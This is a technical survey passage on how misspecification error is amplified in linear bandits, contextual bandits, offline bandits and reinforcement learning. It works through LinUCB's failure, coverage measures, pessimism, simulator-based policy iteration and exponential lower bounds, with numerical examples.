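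Let T = 3d·log(1 + 1/(dε²)), and suppose that the largest disagreement stays above 2ε√T query after query. Each such query then multiplies the determinant of a matrix like G, with a small multiple of the identity added, by at least 3/2. But feature vectors of length at most 1 limit how large that determinant can become, and after about T queries it would exceed the limit. The disagreement must therefore fall below 2ε√T by then, and the regret of the last action queried is at most 2ε(1 + √T). (The published lemma uses a threshold that rises with each query, and one identity in its proof fails in that form. A fixed threshold repairs the proof and gives the same theorem.)

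Here √d appears for a different reason than in the design argument. The learner must allow for an error of ε on each of T queries, and the square root of the sum of the squared errors is then ε√T. Since T is d times a logarithm, the guarantee is slightly weaker than the design's. At d = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, it is about 290ε after as many as 20,700 queries, compared with 91ε after 7,750 for the design. The algorithm must also know ε and choose its queries one at a time, whereas a design fixes them all in advance. Its advantage is that the definition of the eluder dimension does not require a linear reward class.

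### Changing action sets and the failure of LinUCB

In a contextual problem, the actions available to the learner change from round to round. A news site, for example, has a different visitor and different articles each time. Elimination does not suit such problems, and neither does a design computed in advance, so the usual choice is an optimistic algorithm such as LinUCB. It picks the action with the highest value of

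θ̂·φ(a) + β·√(φ(a)ᵀ G⁻¹ φ(a)),

where G is now the identity plus the sum of φφᵀ over the actions played so far. The second term is an exploration bonus for actions whose reward is uncertain because of noise, and β grows slowly with n.

Lattimore and colleagues use a noiseless two-dimensional example to show that LinUCB can fail badly under misspecification. In this example, the best linear approximation to the reward has weights θ = (½, −½).

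| Rounds | Features of the available actions | θ·φ | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half, odd | (ε, 0) | ε/2 | −ε/2 |
| First half, even | (0, ε) | −ε/2 | ε/2 |
| Second half | (2, 1) | ½ | ½ |
| Second half | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

In the first half the learner has no choice of action, and the deviations of size ε reverse the sign of both rewards. After n/4 plays of each action, the fitted weights are close to (−½, ½), the opposite of θ. The prediction for (2, 1) is close to −½, although its reward is ½. The bonus is meant to make up for this error, but it shrinks roughly like √(log n/(nε²)) as the plays accumulate.

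With ε = 0.1 and a million rounds, the prediction is −0.50 and the bonus 0.37. The total is negative, so LinUCB chooses the worthless action (0, 0). This action's zero features add nothing to G, so LinUCB's estimates never change again, and it loses ½ in each of the remaining 500,000 rounds, for a total regret of n/4. (The paper gives the limiting prediction as −1 and the regret as n/2, but its own numbers give −½ and n/4.) For any ε above zero, the regret per round approaches ¼ as n grows, so no fixed multiple of ε bounds it.

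The repair adds a second bonus,

ε · Σ |φ(a)ᵀ G⁻¹ φ(aₛ)|,

where the sum runs over the actions aₛ played in earlier rounds. This is the largest shift in the prediction at a that deviations of up to ε could have caused, the same quantity as in the first line of the proof of Proposition 4.5. In the example it comes to almost exactly 3 for the action (2, 1), which is more than enough to overcome a prediction of −½. The corrected algorithm has regret of order

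d√n·log n + εn√(d·log n),

so its loss per round is again about √d·ε. But ε appears in the bonus, so the learner has to know it or have an upper bound on it. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether an algorithm could do without this knowledge when the action sets change.

### When the number of actions sets the factor

The answer came from algorithms that use a regression method as a component. In *Beyond UCB* (2020), Foster and Rakhlin introduced SquareCB for problems with K actions and an arbitrary reward class, such as a neural network. A regression method predicts the reward of each action in the current context, and SquareCB turns these predictions into probabilities. An action whose prediction is lower than the best one by a gap u gets probability

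1/(K + γu),

and the action with the best prediction gets the rest. The parameter γ controls exploration, with a larger γ concentrating play on the best prediction.

Suppose that over n rounds the regression method's total squared error exceeds that of the best function in the class by at most R. For linear functions, R can be of order d·log n. In the realizable case, Foster and Rakhlin prove regret of order √(KnR). Foster, Gentile and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits*, work first presented in 2020, give the bound under misspecification:

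√(KnR) + εn√K.

The derivation again produces a square root. Exploration costs at most about K/γ per round. Errors in the predictions cost γ times their squared size, which sums to about γ(R + ε²n) over all rounds. Balancing Kn/γ against γ(R + ε²n) gives √(Kn(R + ε²n)), which is at most the sum of the two terms above. (The paper's sketch prints ε where this step needs ε².)

The factor √K is √d with d = K, since predicting separately for each of K actions corresponds to having one feature per action. A network with millions of parameters that chooses among ten actions therefore has a factor of about 3.2, up to constants, however many features its last layer has. Misspecification still causes harm with only ten actions because contexts may never repeat, so the learner has to generalize through the reward class.

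For large or infinite action sets, Foster and colleagues change the sampling rule. They sample actions from a distribution that balances predicted reward against the log determinant of the covariance of the sampled features, which is close to the quantity a Kiefer–Wolfowitz design maximizes. This replaces K with d in both terms.

### Learning without knowing ε

Setting γ well still requires knowing ε, which is hard to estimate from the data because it depends on rewards that the learner has not observed.

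Foster and colleagues instead run about log n copies of their algorithm side by side, tuned to misspecification levels of e⁻¹, e⁻², e⁻³ and so on. For a million rounds that makes 13 copies. If a copy is tuned to ε′ and the true level is ε, its misspecification cost is about

(ε′/ε + ε/ε′) · εn√d,

so a guess that is wrong by a factor of ten in either direction makes this cost about five times as high as a correct guess would. Unless ε is negligibly small, one copy on the grid is within a factor e of the truth, where the increase is at most about 1.5 times.

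A master algorithm, itself a bandit algorithm whose actions are the copies, decides which copy acts in each round. The difficulty is that a copy learns only when the master selects it. If the master has at some point given the best copy a selection probability of only q, the estimation term in that copy's regret bound can grow by a factor of √(1/q). Foster and colleagues use a master whose own regret bound contains a negative term of the same size, and the two cancel. The cancellation does not require knowledge of ε, because unequal selection inflates only the estimation term and leaves the misspecification term alone. For linear rewards the result is regret of order

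d√n·log n + εn√d,

which settles the question that Lattimore and colleagues had left open.

The ε in this bound is also less strict than the uniform one. It is the root mean square, over rounds, of the worst error among the actions available in each round, so a context in which the model is badly wrong has little effect if it is rare. A variant of the algorithm replaces √d in the misspecification term with the square root of the average dimension that the available actions span. In news recommendation, this average dimension can be much smaller than d because every action in a round shares the same visitor's features.

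Since the lower bound shows that √d cannot in general be improved by more than logarithmic factors, later work has mostly simplified what the learner needs to run. Foster and colleagues assume a regression method that performs well on a stream of data in any order. *Tractable contextual bandits beyond realizability* (2020) uses a very similar average measure of misspecification but relies on constrained regression on a fixed batch of data. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021) needs only ordinary batch regression and no master algorithm. Its learner returns to a safe policy when it finds evidence that misspecification is increasing its regret.

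*Taming the Monster Every Context* extends the finite-action result of Krishnamurthy and colleagues to two settings, measuring misspecification in the worst case over contexts and actions. In the first, rewards are linear in the features, with weights that vary by context. The second has a large action set and compares the learner with the best policy that spreads its choices over at least a given fraction of the actions, rather than with the single best action. The method refits its reward model only about log n times over n rounds. Its main guarantees assume that contexts are drawn independently from one distribution, though an extension allows mild shifts. Foster and colleagues allow any sequence of contexts and action sets that does not depend on the learner's choices.

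## Fixed datasets, where coverage takes the place of dimension

The guarantee of order √d·ε requires a learner that chooses where to measure, but often someone else has already chosen. Hospital records contain the treatments that doctors chose, and a shop's logs contain the products that its current system recommends. Jiang and Xie (*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, 2025) point out that learners in such fields use existing records because trying arbitrary actions on patients or customers can harm them. The loss from misspecification then depends on how well the records cover the actions the learner might choose, and there are two main ways to measure this coverage.

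### Two measures of coverage

Let μ(a) be the share of the data that consists of action a, and let π(a) be the probability that a policy takes that action. The density-ratio coverage of the policy is

max over a of π(a)/μ(a).

A policy's coverage is infinite if the policy ever takes an action that the data lack, and larger values are worse. In contextual problems, a stands for a context together with an action. A policy that always takes an action making up 1% of the data has a coverage of 100. Data spread evenly over k actions give a coverage of k to every policy that sticks to one action, and no allocation gives all of these policies a coverage below k. Policies that randomize can have much better coverage. If the data are uniform over a million actions and the policy is uniform over half of them, its coverage is only 2.

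If C is the density-ratio coverage, no action is more than C times as likely under the policy as in the data. The mean squared error of any function under the policy is therefore at most C times its mean squared error on the data.

Feature coverage makes the same comparison for linear functions only:

max over u of (average of (u·φ(a))² under π) / (average of (u·φ(a))² under μ).

Here u ranges over all weight vectors, so u·φ(a) can be the difference between any two linear reward functions. The ratio is large when two such functions can differ much more at the actions the policy takes than on the data. For a policy that always takes action b, the ratio equals φ(b)ᵀG⁻¹φ(b), the quantity s(b) from experimental design, with G computed from each action's share of the data.

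Suppose half of the data come from an action with features (1, 0) and half from an action with features (0, 1). A third action, with features (1, 1), never appears, so its density-ratio coverage is infinite. Its feature coverage is only 4, because G is half the identity matrix. If rewards are linear, the learner can estimate the third reward by adding its estimates of the first two, and with n observations of noise variance σ², the sum has variance 4σ²/n. If the first two rewards each exceed their linear values by ε, the sum is off by 2ε, which is ε times the square root of the feature coverage. Feature coverage cannot be infinite when density-ratio coverage is finite, because the conversion of errors holds for every function, including u·φ.

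Jiang and Xie also give a finer measure for learners that only need to estimate a policy's average reward. It replaces the features of the policy's individual actions with their average. A policy that chooses (1, 1) and (−1, −1) equally often has average features (0, 0), so its average reward is 0 under any linear reward function, and the learner needs no data to estimate it. The finer measure doesn't help a learner that must choose a single action, because the average is then that action's feature vector.

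### What least squares does with unlimited data

Suppose the reward class contains a function within ε of the truth at every action. With unlimited data, least squares returns the function with the lowest mean squared error on the data. That error is at most ε², because the good function already achieves this. Under a policy with density-ratio coverage C, the mean squared error is therefore at most C·ε². For n samples and a class of N functions, Amortila and colleagues, in their paper on misspecified regression, prove a bound of order

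C·ε² + C·log(N/δ)/n

with probability 1 − δ. More data shrink only the second term.

Their Proposition 2.2 shows that the first term can be real. For any ε and C with √C·ε ≤ ½, they set up the two-function class introduced earlier so that least squares, given infinite data, has a squared error as close to C·ε² as one likes. With ε = 0.05 and C = 100, the two candidates look like this:

| | Error on 99% of the data | Error on the other 1% | Mean squared error on all the data | Squared error on the 1% |
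|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Second candidate | 0 | 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |

The candidates have the same mean squared error on the data. If the second candidate's error on the 1% is 0.49 instead of 0.5, its mean squared error falls to 0.0024, and least squares selects it once the sample is large enough. For a policy that operates only in the 1% region, the squared error is then 0.24, nearly 100 times that of the rejected candidate.

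A small bandit problem shows how the prediction error in Proposition 2.2 can become regret. A common action makes up 99% of the data and has reward 0.90, and a rare action makes up the other 1% and has reward 0.50. The first candidate predicts 0.95 for the common action and 0.55 for the rare one, while the second predicts 0.90 and 0.99. These candidates have the same errors as those in the previous paragraph, so least squares returns the second, and maximizing its predicted reward selects the rare action. The regret is 0.40, or eight times ε. The argument for the 2ε benchmark, with √C·ε as the error at each of the two actions compared, shows that the regret cannot exceed 2√C·ε.

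Some natural substitutes for least squares do not solve the problem either. Amortila and colleagues consider methods that return a mixture of candidate functions. In the example with errors of 0.05 and 0.5, the mixture that best fits the data gives each candidate half the weight. This lowers the error on the rare region to 0.275, but its square, 0.076, is still 30 times ε². Minimizing the largest deviation from any observed reward can fail even when one candidate is exactly right. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise, and the candidates for its mean are ¼ and ½. Once the data contain a single reward of 1, the largest deviation is ¾ for the correct candidate and ½ for the wrong one, so the method picks the wrong one from then on.

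Reweighting the data to resemble the policy's choices would remove the mismatch if the policy were known in advance, but in a decision problem the policy depends on the function that the regression returns.

### Other methods can use the same data

Proposition 2.2 applies only to least squares. With unlimited data in the bandit example, a learner can average the rare action's rewards, get 0.50, and reject the action.

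Averaging the rewards for each action separately takes too many samples when there are many actions, and it is impossible when contexts never repeat. Importance weighting avoids this by estimating the value of a whole policy. It multiplies each observed reward by the ratio of the policy's probability of taking that action to the logging policy's probability of taking it, then averages the products. In the example, when the learner evaluates the policy "always take the rare action", observations of that action get weight 100 and the others get weight 0, so the estimate approaches the correct value of 0.50. Jiang and Xie note that firms use this method for contextual bandits. For a single decision, its error is of order √(C·log(1/δ)/n), and the calculation uses no reward function.

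This gives a simple way to avoid amplifying ε. The learner lists the policies that maximize each of the N functions in the reward class, estimates each policy's value by importance weighting, and chooses the best. One function in the class is within ε of the truth everywhere, so its policy has regret of at most 2ε. If every policy on the list has density-ratio coverage of at most C, the chosen policy's regret is at most 2ε plus an estimation error of order √(C·log(N/δ)/n). The method needs the logging probabilities, as *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓₚ Confidence Sets* (2022) points out, and the learner has to estimate them if nobody recorded them. Amortila and colleagues propose disagreement-based regression, which makes the regression itself robust and does not need these probabilities.

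Both methods need a sample that is large compared with C. If an action makes up one millionth of the data distribution, a dataset of 10,000 observations has about a 1% chance of including it. The action's density-ratio coverage is finite, but a learner with this dataset is almost always in the same position as one whose data could never include the action.

### A paying action that the data never contain

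If the data contain no examples of an action, no algorithm can remove the amplification. Amortila and colleagues remark that the known lower bounds for online learners extend to offline data if one measures coverage through features, which makes an error of order ε√C unavoidable even with infinite data. They do not write out the construction, but it can be short for a single decision.

Let d = 100, and suppose the data contains 100 actions in equal shares, all with reward 0, whose feature vectors are the coordinate axes. Another 100 actions never appear in the data. Their features have coordinates of 0.1 or −0.1, with signs taken from the rows of a Hadamard matrix (a square matrix of 1s and −1s with orthogonal rows), so the 100 vectors are mutually orthogonal. One of the unseen actions has reward 0.5, and the other 99 have reward 0.

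A linear function whose weights are 0.5 times the feature vector of the rewarded action predicts 0.5 for that action, 0 for the other unseen actions, and 0.05 or −0.05 for each action in the data. The rewards are therefore within ε = 0.05 of a linear function, whichever unseen action is rewarded.

The data span all 100 directions of feature space, but every recorded reward is zero in each of the 100 possible problems. Because the dataset is fixed, the learner cannot try an unseen action to tell these problems apart. If the rewarding action is equally likely to be any of the 100, every algorithm selects it with probability at most 1/100 and has an average regret of at least 0.495. Every algorithm therefore has a regret of at least 0.495 in at least one of the 100 problems.

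G is the identity matrix divided by 100, so each unseen action has a feature coverage of C = 100, and √C·ε = 0.5. The least-squares example had the same values of C and ε, but C was a density ratio there, and a better algorithm could avoid the amplification. No algorithm can avoid it in this example, where C is the feature coverage and the density ratio is infinite.

The online construction of Lattimore and colleagues needed far more than d actions to make searching through them impractical, and the overlap between the actions' feature vectors put the logarithm of k into the bound. An offline learner cannot search, so 100 unseen actions are enough, their feature vectors can be orthogonal, and the bound has no logarithm. An online learner would solve this 100-action version with at most 99 queries. With randomly drawn features, as in the online proof, the offline argument gives ε√C divided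 by a factor of order √(log k).

The loss depends on coverage rather than on the dimension itself. If we multiply the features of the unseen actions by 3 and keep the data the same, C rises to 900. The same argument then allows a hidden reward of 30ε instead of 10ε, although d is still 100. The same factor of 10 can arise even when d = 1. In the earlier example with features 0.1, 1 and −1 and data only at 0.1, the feature coverage of the other two actions is 1/0.1² = 100. With ε = 0.1, this gives √C·ε = 1, which equals the regret that every algorithm had on one of the two problems.

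Least squares nearly attains this lower bound. The first three steps in the proof of Proposition 4.5 of Lattimore and colleagues apply to any dataset that spans the feature space, so with unlimited observations the least-squares prediction at action b is within ε(1 + √s(b)) of the true reward. If C is the largest feature coverage of any action, maximizing the prediction gives regret of at most

2ε(1 + √C).

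In the example, that is 22ε. The lower bound is about half as large, at 10.9ε, because multiplying the weights by 10/11 reduces the largest error from 0.05 to about 0.045.

The √d in the online theory is therefore the best case of √C, which an online learner reaches by collecting its data according to a Kiefer–Wolfowitz design. An offline learner's C may be far larger, because the people who logged the data were not trying to cover feature space evenly.

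### An error that is small only on average

So far ε has been a worst-case error, so some function in the class is accurate under every policy. In practice, we often know only that some function has a small root-mean-square error over the data. Under this weaker assumption, amplification is unavoidable even when every policy has finite density-ratio coverage.

Amortila and colleagues show this for learners that must return a function from the class. Without the first candidate, the class in their example contains only the function that errs by 0.5 on 1% of the data, so the learner must return it. Its root-mean-square error is 0.05, but its error on the rare region is ten times as large.

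A learner can still fail even if it may return any policy and use any method, including importance weighting. Suppose a website chooses between two actions for each visitor. The first always has reward 0. The second has reward 0.5 for half of the visitors and −0.5 for the rest, with no pattern that would help predict the reward for a new visitor. The second action appears in 1% of log entries, and there are far more visitors than log entries. The reward class contains only the function that is 0 everywhere, whose root-mean-square error over the logs is √(0.01 × 0.5²) = 0.05.

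Every policy has density-ratio coverage of at most 100. The best policy takes the second action exactly when its reward is positive, and its average reward is 0.25 per visitor. A learned policy gets zero average reward on visitors who are not in the logs, whatever it does, so its regret is close to 0.25, or ½·√C·ε. A longer log doesn't help if the number of visitors is larger still. The worst-case error in this problem is 0.5, so the regret is within the usual benchmark of twice that error. The amplification arises entirely because the data give little weight to the action on which the function is wrong.

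This does not contradict the guarantee from importance weighting, which compares the learner with policies derived from the reward class. One of those policies is within 2ε of the best under the worst-case assumption, but all of them may be poor under the average assumption, and there are too many possible policies to rank them all using the data.

### What pessimism repairs

Pessimism means choosing the action with the highest lower bound on its reward, which penalizes actions that the data cover poorly. Let L(a) be at most r(a) for every action, and let c maximize L. For any comparator b,

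r(b) − r(c) ≤ r(b) − L(c) ≤ r(b) − L(b).

The regret against b depends only on how far L falls below b's true value. Jiang and Xie contrast this with maximizing an ordinary estimate, which requires accuracy at every action the learner might choose. A pessimistic learner can compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly.

For example, suppose one action appears 10,000 times in the data and gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, while a thousand other actions appear twice each and give a reward of 1 with probability 0.3. About 90 of the thousand will have given a reward of 1 both times, so their average is 1. Maximizing the average selects one of these, whose expected reward is 0.4 lower than the common action's. If the confidence intervals are set to hold for all the actions at once, the margin of error is about 0.025 for the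 common action and more than 1 for the others, so the common action has the highest lower bound.

*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) bounds the expected regret of a pessimistic learner in contextual bandits with m contexts and n observations. Against a deterministic comparator policy with density-ratio coverage C, the regret is at most of order √(m(C−1)/n) + m/n, up to logarithms. The comparator need not be the best policy. When the data consist only of the comparator's own choices, C is 1 and the slower first term vanishes. The learner estimates the reward of each context-action pair separately, so there is no reward class to misspecify and all of the regret is estimation error.

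A margin of error that reflects only noise does not protect against misspecification, because it shrinks to zero as data accumulate. One standard form of pessimism keeps every function whose squared loss is close to the lowest and uses the smallest prediction among them as the lower bound. In the bandit example, with infinite data and a threshold that shrinks to zero, only the second candidate remains. Its prediction of 0.99 for the rare action becomes the lower bound, even though the actual reward is 0.50, and the learner makes the same choice as before. Steier's (2025) survey, *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, describes this kind of failure, in which the learner confidently fits the wrong function, and concludes that pessimism cannot protect against systematic bias.

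That conclusion is too strong if the learner knows ε. It can then keep all functions whose mean squared error on the data is within ε² of the lowest. Both candidates survive, the lower bounds become 0.90 for the common action and 0.55 for the rare one, and the learner chooses correctly. In general, this rule never discards the function that is accurate everywhere, and every function it keeps has a mean squared error of at most 2ε². With unlimited data, its regret is therefore at most

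ε(1 + √(2C)),

where C is the density-ratio coverage of the comparator alone. For linear rewards, subtracting ε(1 + √s(a)) from the least-squares prediction has a similar effect and gives regret of at most 2ε(1 + √s(b)) against comparator b. This penalty bounds the same prediction error as the extra bonus that repaired LinUCB, with the opposite sign. An offline learner has no way to verify the ε it needs for either rule, because ε depends on the rewards of actions that the data may not contain.

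Pessimism also does not remove the factor √C when the comparator itself is poorly covered. In the problem with 100 unseen actions, a cautious learner can choose an action in the data, which has no regret against any other action in the data but loses 0.5 to the hidden one. No penalty can change this, since the lower bound applies to every algorithm. When decisions are sequential, good coverage of the comparator does not guarantee even a loss proportional to ε. Golowich and Moitra (2024) prove in *The Role of Inherent Bellman Error in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that with just two decision steps and two features, every offline algorithm can lose an amount of order √ε, where ε is now a sequential counterpart of the misspecification error.

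## Sequential decisions, where the loss can be worse than √d·ε

In a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential decisions, an action affects the next state as well as the immediate reward, unlike in a bandit problem. At each step the learner observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Some problems last a fixed number of steps H, called the horizon. Others never end, and a reward t steps ahead is weighted by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is below 1. The effective horizon is then 1/(1−γ), so γ = 0.99 corresponds to about 100 steps.

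The value of an action under a policy is the expected total reward from taking that action and then following the policy. It equals

r(s, a) + γ × (average value of the next state).

The Bellman backup of an estimate is this expression with the true next-state values replaced by the estimate. In a fixed-horizon problem, γ is 1, and a learner can fit the last step first and then work backwards, using each fit to compute the labels for the previous step. Let ε now be the misspecification error of the value functions, meaning the largest gap at any state and action between a policy's values and the nearest linear function.

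Working backwards passes errors from each step to the one before it. If the fit at step h+1 is off by e, the labels at step h are off by up to e. Proposition 4.5 of Lattimore and colleagues then bounds the error at step h only by ε + (ε + e)√(2d), even when the learner chooses its measurements well. With d = 50, the factor √(2d) is 10, and the bound grows from 11ε to 121ε, 1,221ε and 12,221ε over four steps, so an ε of 0.0001 could lead to an error of more than 1. Whether errors must grow this much depends on what data the learner can collect.

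### Two actions per step are enough

Du and colleagues put their hidden-reward problem into a binary tree. The learner starts at the root and goes left or right at each step, and exactly one state on the last level has reward 1. Each trajectory runs from the root to one leaf and tests only that leaf. A tree with H levels has 2^(H−1) leaves, so finding the reward is equivalent to the single-step search with exponentially many actions.

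The states on each level get nearly orthogonal feature vectors, as in the single-step construction. Whatever policy the learner follows, at most one choice on each level leads to the paying leaf, so the same choice of weights fits the policy's values on that level. The logarithm of the number of leaves is proportional to H, and the condition for the construction becomes ε of order √(H/d). Theorem 4.1 of the paper states that a learner needs at least of order

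min( number of states, 2^H, exp(dε²/16) )

trajectories to find, with probability 0.9, a policy with regret of at most ½.

Each state here offers only two actions, and the exponential number comes from combining them into sequences. This answers one doubt about whether the bandit bound matters in practice, which was that it needs a huge number of actions. The bound for the tree also holds when the learner knows the whole tree and lacks only the rewards, so the difficulty doesn't come from having to learn where actions lead. Du and colleagues point out that, for deterministic problems like this one, earlier work by Wen and Van Roy gives a learner that needs only polynomially many trajectories if the optimal values are exactly linear. The tree is therefore hard because of the approximation error.

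Modelling the transitions instead of the values does not by itself avoid the lower bound, which still applies when linear functions approximate every transition probability and every reward to within ε. This requirement is weak when there are many possible next states, because small errors in individual probabilities can add up. Polynomial guarantees exist if the errors summed over next states are small.

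The loss in the tree is of order √(d/H)·ε, which is no worse than in a bandit problem. When losses can recur at every step, the loss is also multiplied by a factor that depends on the horizon.

### What the horizon costs a learner with a simulator

A simulator lets the learner start from any state and action it likes. Lattimore and colleagues use this to stop errors from compounding through the labels. Their algorithm, a form of approximate policy iteration, selects a small set of state-action pairs by near-optimal experimental design, simulates the current policy from each pair several times, and averages the total rewards. It uses least squares to extend these averages to all other pairs, switches to the policy that takes the action with the highest estimated value in each state, and repeats the process.

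Since the simulations measure long-run values directly, √d enters only once per evaluation. Each estimate is accurate to within

ω = ε(1 + 3√(2d)),

where the 3 allows for simulation error as well as misspecification. The final policy has regret of at most a constant times ε√d/(1−γ)², using a number of samples of order d/(ε²(1−γ)⁴), up to logarithms. The paper ends with the remark that its authors believe the factor 1/(1−γ)² cannot be improved, but it gives no proof.

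*Confident Approximate Policy Iteration for Efficient Local Planning in q^π-realizable MDPs* (Weisz, György and colleagues, 2022), which shares two authors with the earlier paper, showed that this belief was wrong by reaching regret of order ε√d/(1−γ), up to logarithms. Ordinary policy iteration switches to whichever action has the highest estimate, even if its lead is smaller than the estimation error. The new algorithm changes only this rule, switching only when the lead exceeds 2ω, so that the new action is certain to be better.

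A short calculation, which neither paper gives in this form, shows why this saves a factor of the horizon. Let the loss of a policy be its largest shortfall from the optimal value in any state. An ordinary update can pick an action that is worse than the old one by up to 2ω, and the new policy may repeat this mistake at every step, at a total cost of up to 2ω/(1−γ). This gives

new loss ≤ γ × old loss + 2ω/(1−γ),

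which settles at 2ω/(1−γ)². A cautious update never lowers the policy's value in any state. It only forgoes improvements, each worth at most 4ω, so that

new loss ≤ γ × old loss + 4ω,

which settles at 4ω/(1−γ). For d = 100, ε = 0.0001 and γ = 0.99, the first limit is about 87 and the second about 1.7, when the largest possible total reward is 100.

Weisz and colleagues credit an earlier algorithm by Yin and others with the same regret bound, but the number of queries it needs grows like 1/ε⁴ instead of 1/ε². Their own algorithm also works with a more limited simulator, which can return only to states it has already visited. In exchange, it needs more memory and computation.

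They also prove that the remaining horizon factor is necessary. To guarantee regret of at most α, for α up to about 1% of the largest possible total when γ is close to 1, a learner needs a number of queries exponential in

d · (ε / (α(1−γ)))².

Apart from constants, this is the exponent of Corollary 3.3 with the single-step tolerance δ replaced by α(1−γ). A learner with a simulator therefore has to accept a loss of order √d·ε times the horizon, unless it makes exponentially many queries.

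### Estimating values from fixed data

An offline learner has no simulator, so it has to estimate long-run values by combining the individual transitions in its dataset, each of which contains a state, an action, a reward and a next state. This can fail even when the learner only needs to evaluate a single given policy.

In an invented example, two states have single features 0.5 and 1, and the discount factor is 0.49. From the first state, the policy earns nothing and moves to the second, where it stays forever. The second state pays 0.51 per step in one version of the problem and −0.51 in the other, so its value is 1 or −1, and the value of the first state is 0.49 or −0.49. A weight of about 0.993 in the first version, or −0.993 in the second, fits both states' values to within ε = 0.0067. If the data contain only transitions out of the first state, they look the same in both versions.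 However large the dataset, any estimate of the second state's value is therefore off by at least 1, or 150 times ε, in at least one version.

The feature coverage of the second state is only (1/0.5)² = 4. In a one-step problem, this would limit the error to 3ε, because the learner would observe the first state's value directly. Here it sees a reward of 0 and a next state whose value is also unknown. All it can do is look for a weight θ with

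0.5θ = 0 + 0.49θ,

and a large change in θ barely changes the difference between the two sides. If γ is exactly 0.5, every θ satisfies the equation. The value function is then exactly linear, and unlimited data still do not determine it.

Least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD) solves this equation for d features. In their paper on value estimation, Amortila and colleagues compare LSTD's approximation factor, the multiplier in their oracle inequality, with the best factor any method can achieve given unlimited data. The result depends on how one measures error, whether every state appears in the data, and whether the learner can tell apart states with identical features. If the learner sees only the features, those states are aliased.

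| Data | Root-mean-square error over the data | Worst-case error over states |
|---|---|---|
| Some states may be missing, aliased or not | √(1 + (γp/q)²) | 1 + (1+γ)/σ |
| Every state present, aliased | √(1 + (γp/q)²) | 1/(2(1−γ)) |
| Every state present, not aliased | 1 | 1 |

The expressions with p, q and σ are correct up to constants and in certain ranges of the parameters. All three quantities describe the data. The number σ is the smallest singular value of the matrix

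A = average of φ(s)(φ(s) − γφ(s′))ᵀ,

where s′ is the state that follows s. It measures how close the equation for the weights is to having no unique solution. In the example σ is 0.005, so the formula gives 299, about twice the actual factor of 150. The quantity q is the corresponding singular value after rescaling the features so that they have equal weight in every direction of the data.

The third quantity, p, measures how far transitions carry errors out of the well-recorded region. Moving a function one step along the transitions and then taking its best linear fit can increase its root-mean-square size over the data, and p is the largest factor by which it can do so. In the example, p is infinite because the first state leads to a state that does not appear in the data.

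If every state is present and identifiable, a learner with unlimited data can determine all the rewards and transition probabilities, compute the true values, and return their best linear fit, which explains the factors of 1. Aliasing prevents this, and the worst-case factor rises to half the horizon, or 50 for γ = 0.99. With γ = 0, the problem is ordinary supervised regression, and the root-mean-square factor is 1.

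These factors apply to estimating the whole value function. Estimating only the policy's total reward from a given starting state is easier, and a good estimate may exist even when the factor for the whole function is large.

### Exponential hardness without misspecification

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove a lower bound that holds even with much better data than in the two-state example. Every policy's value function is exactly linear in the features, so ε is zero, and at each step the data cover all d feature directions as evenly as possible. Any algorithm still needs at least on the order of (d/2)^H samples to estimate a policy's value to within a constant error with probability 0.9. For ten features and ten steps, (d/2)^H is almost ten million.

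Their construction has only two actions and on the order of dH states. A simplified chain, different from their instance, shows the mechanism. Let d = 100 and H = 4. At each step, the data contain 100 actions whose feature vectors are the coordinate axes, but the policy takes an unrecorded action whose features are all 0.1. Each recorded action before the last step has reward 0 and leads to the next state of the chain. If the recorded actions at the last step have a mean reward of 0.0001 and values are linear in the features, the unrecorded action there is worth 100 × 0.1 × 0.0001 = 0.001. Every recorded action one step earlier leads to that state and is therefore also worth 0.001, which makes the unrecorded action at that step worth 0.01. The value grows tenfold with each step back, so the policy's total value from the first step is 1.

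If the last rewards have mean 0 instead, the policy's value is 0. To tell the cases apart, the learner has to distinguish a mean of 0.0001 from 0. When individual rewards are 1 or −1, that takes on the order of d^H = 100 million samples. Each step multiplies the estimation error by √d = 10, the square root of the feature coverage.

Wang and colleagues call this geometric error amplification. They show that standard least-squares policy evaluation is unbiased in their problem, but its variance grows exponentially with H. Importance weighting avoided amplification for single decisions, but here its weights can also grow exponentially with H, because it multiplies the probability ratios from all the steps. A ratio of 2 at each of 20 steps gives some trajectories a weight of about a million. The result extends from evaluation to regret if the learner must first choose between a safe reward of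 ½ and entering the hard problem, since choosing well requires knowing the hard problem's value.

This difficulty differs from the amplification of ε, because with enough data the learner in the chain finds the right answer and has no regret. But the same chain can also amplify a misspecification error. Suppose that the last recorded rewards are exactly 0 in both cases, but that in one of them the unrecorded actions have the values computed above, up to 1 at the first step. The value functions are then within ε = 0.0001 of linear, and they deviate only at the recorded actions of the last step. The two datasets are identical however large they are, so any estimate of the first-step value is off by at least ½, or 5,000ε, in one of the two cases. In this chain the unavoidable factor grows like d^(H/2).

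Online learners also face exponential lower bounds that do not depend on ε. Du and colleagues prove that a learner can need at least order min(2^H, 2^d) trajectories even when the optimal policy is exactly linear in the features and separates the best action from the others by a clear margin. With H = 1, the same task would be an easy classification problem. They left open whether exactly linear optimal values are enough for efficient online learning. *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap* (2021) shows that they are not, even when the best action in each state beats the others by a constant amount. Assuming that the class contains the optimal policy or value function is therefore too weak to guarantee efficient learning in sequential problems, and positive results usually also need an assumption about the Bellman backups.

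### Inherent Bellman error

The most common such requirement is a small inherent Bellman error. Take any linear function of bounded size at step h+1 and compute

r(s, a) + average over next states s′ of the largest value of the function at s′.

This is the function's backup under the policy that maximizes the function. The inherent Bellman error is small if, for every such function, some linear function at step h is close to the backup at all states and actions. Golowich and Moitra define the error as twice the largest such distance. In a one-step problem, the backup is just the reward, so the inherent Bellman error is twice the reward's misspecification error. From here on, ε denotes the inherent Bellman error.

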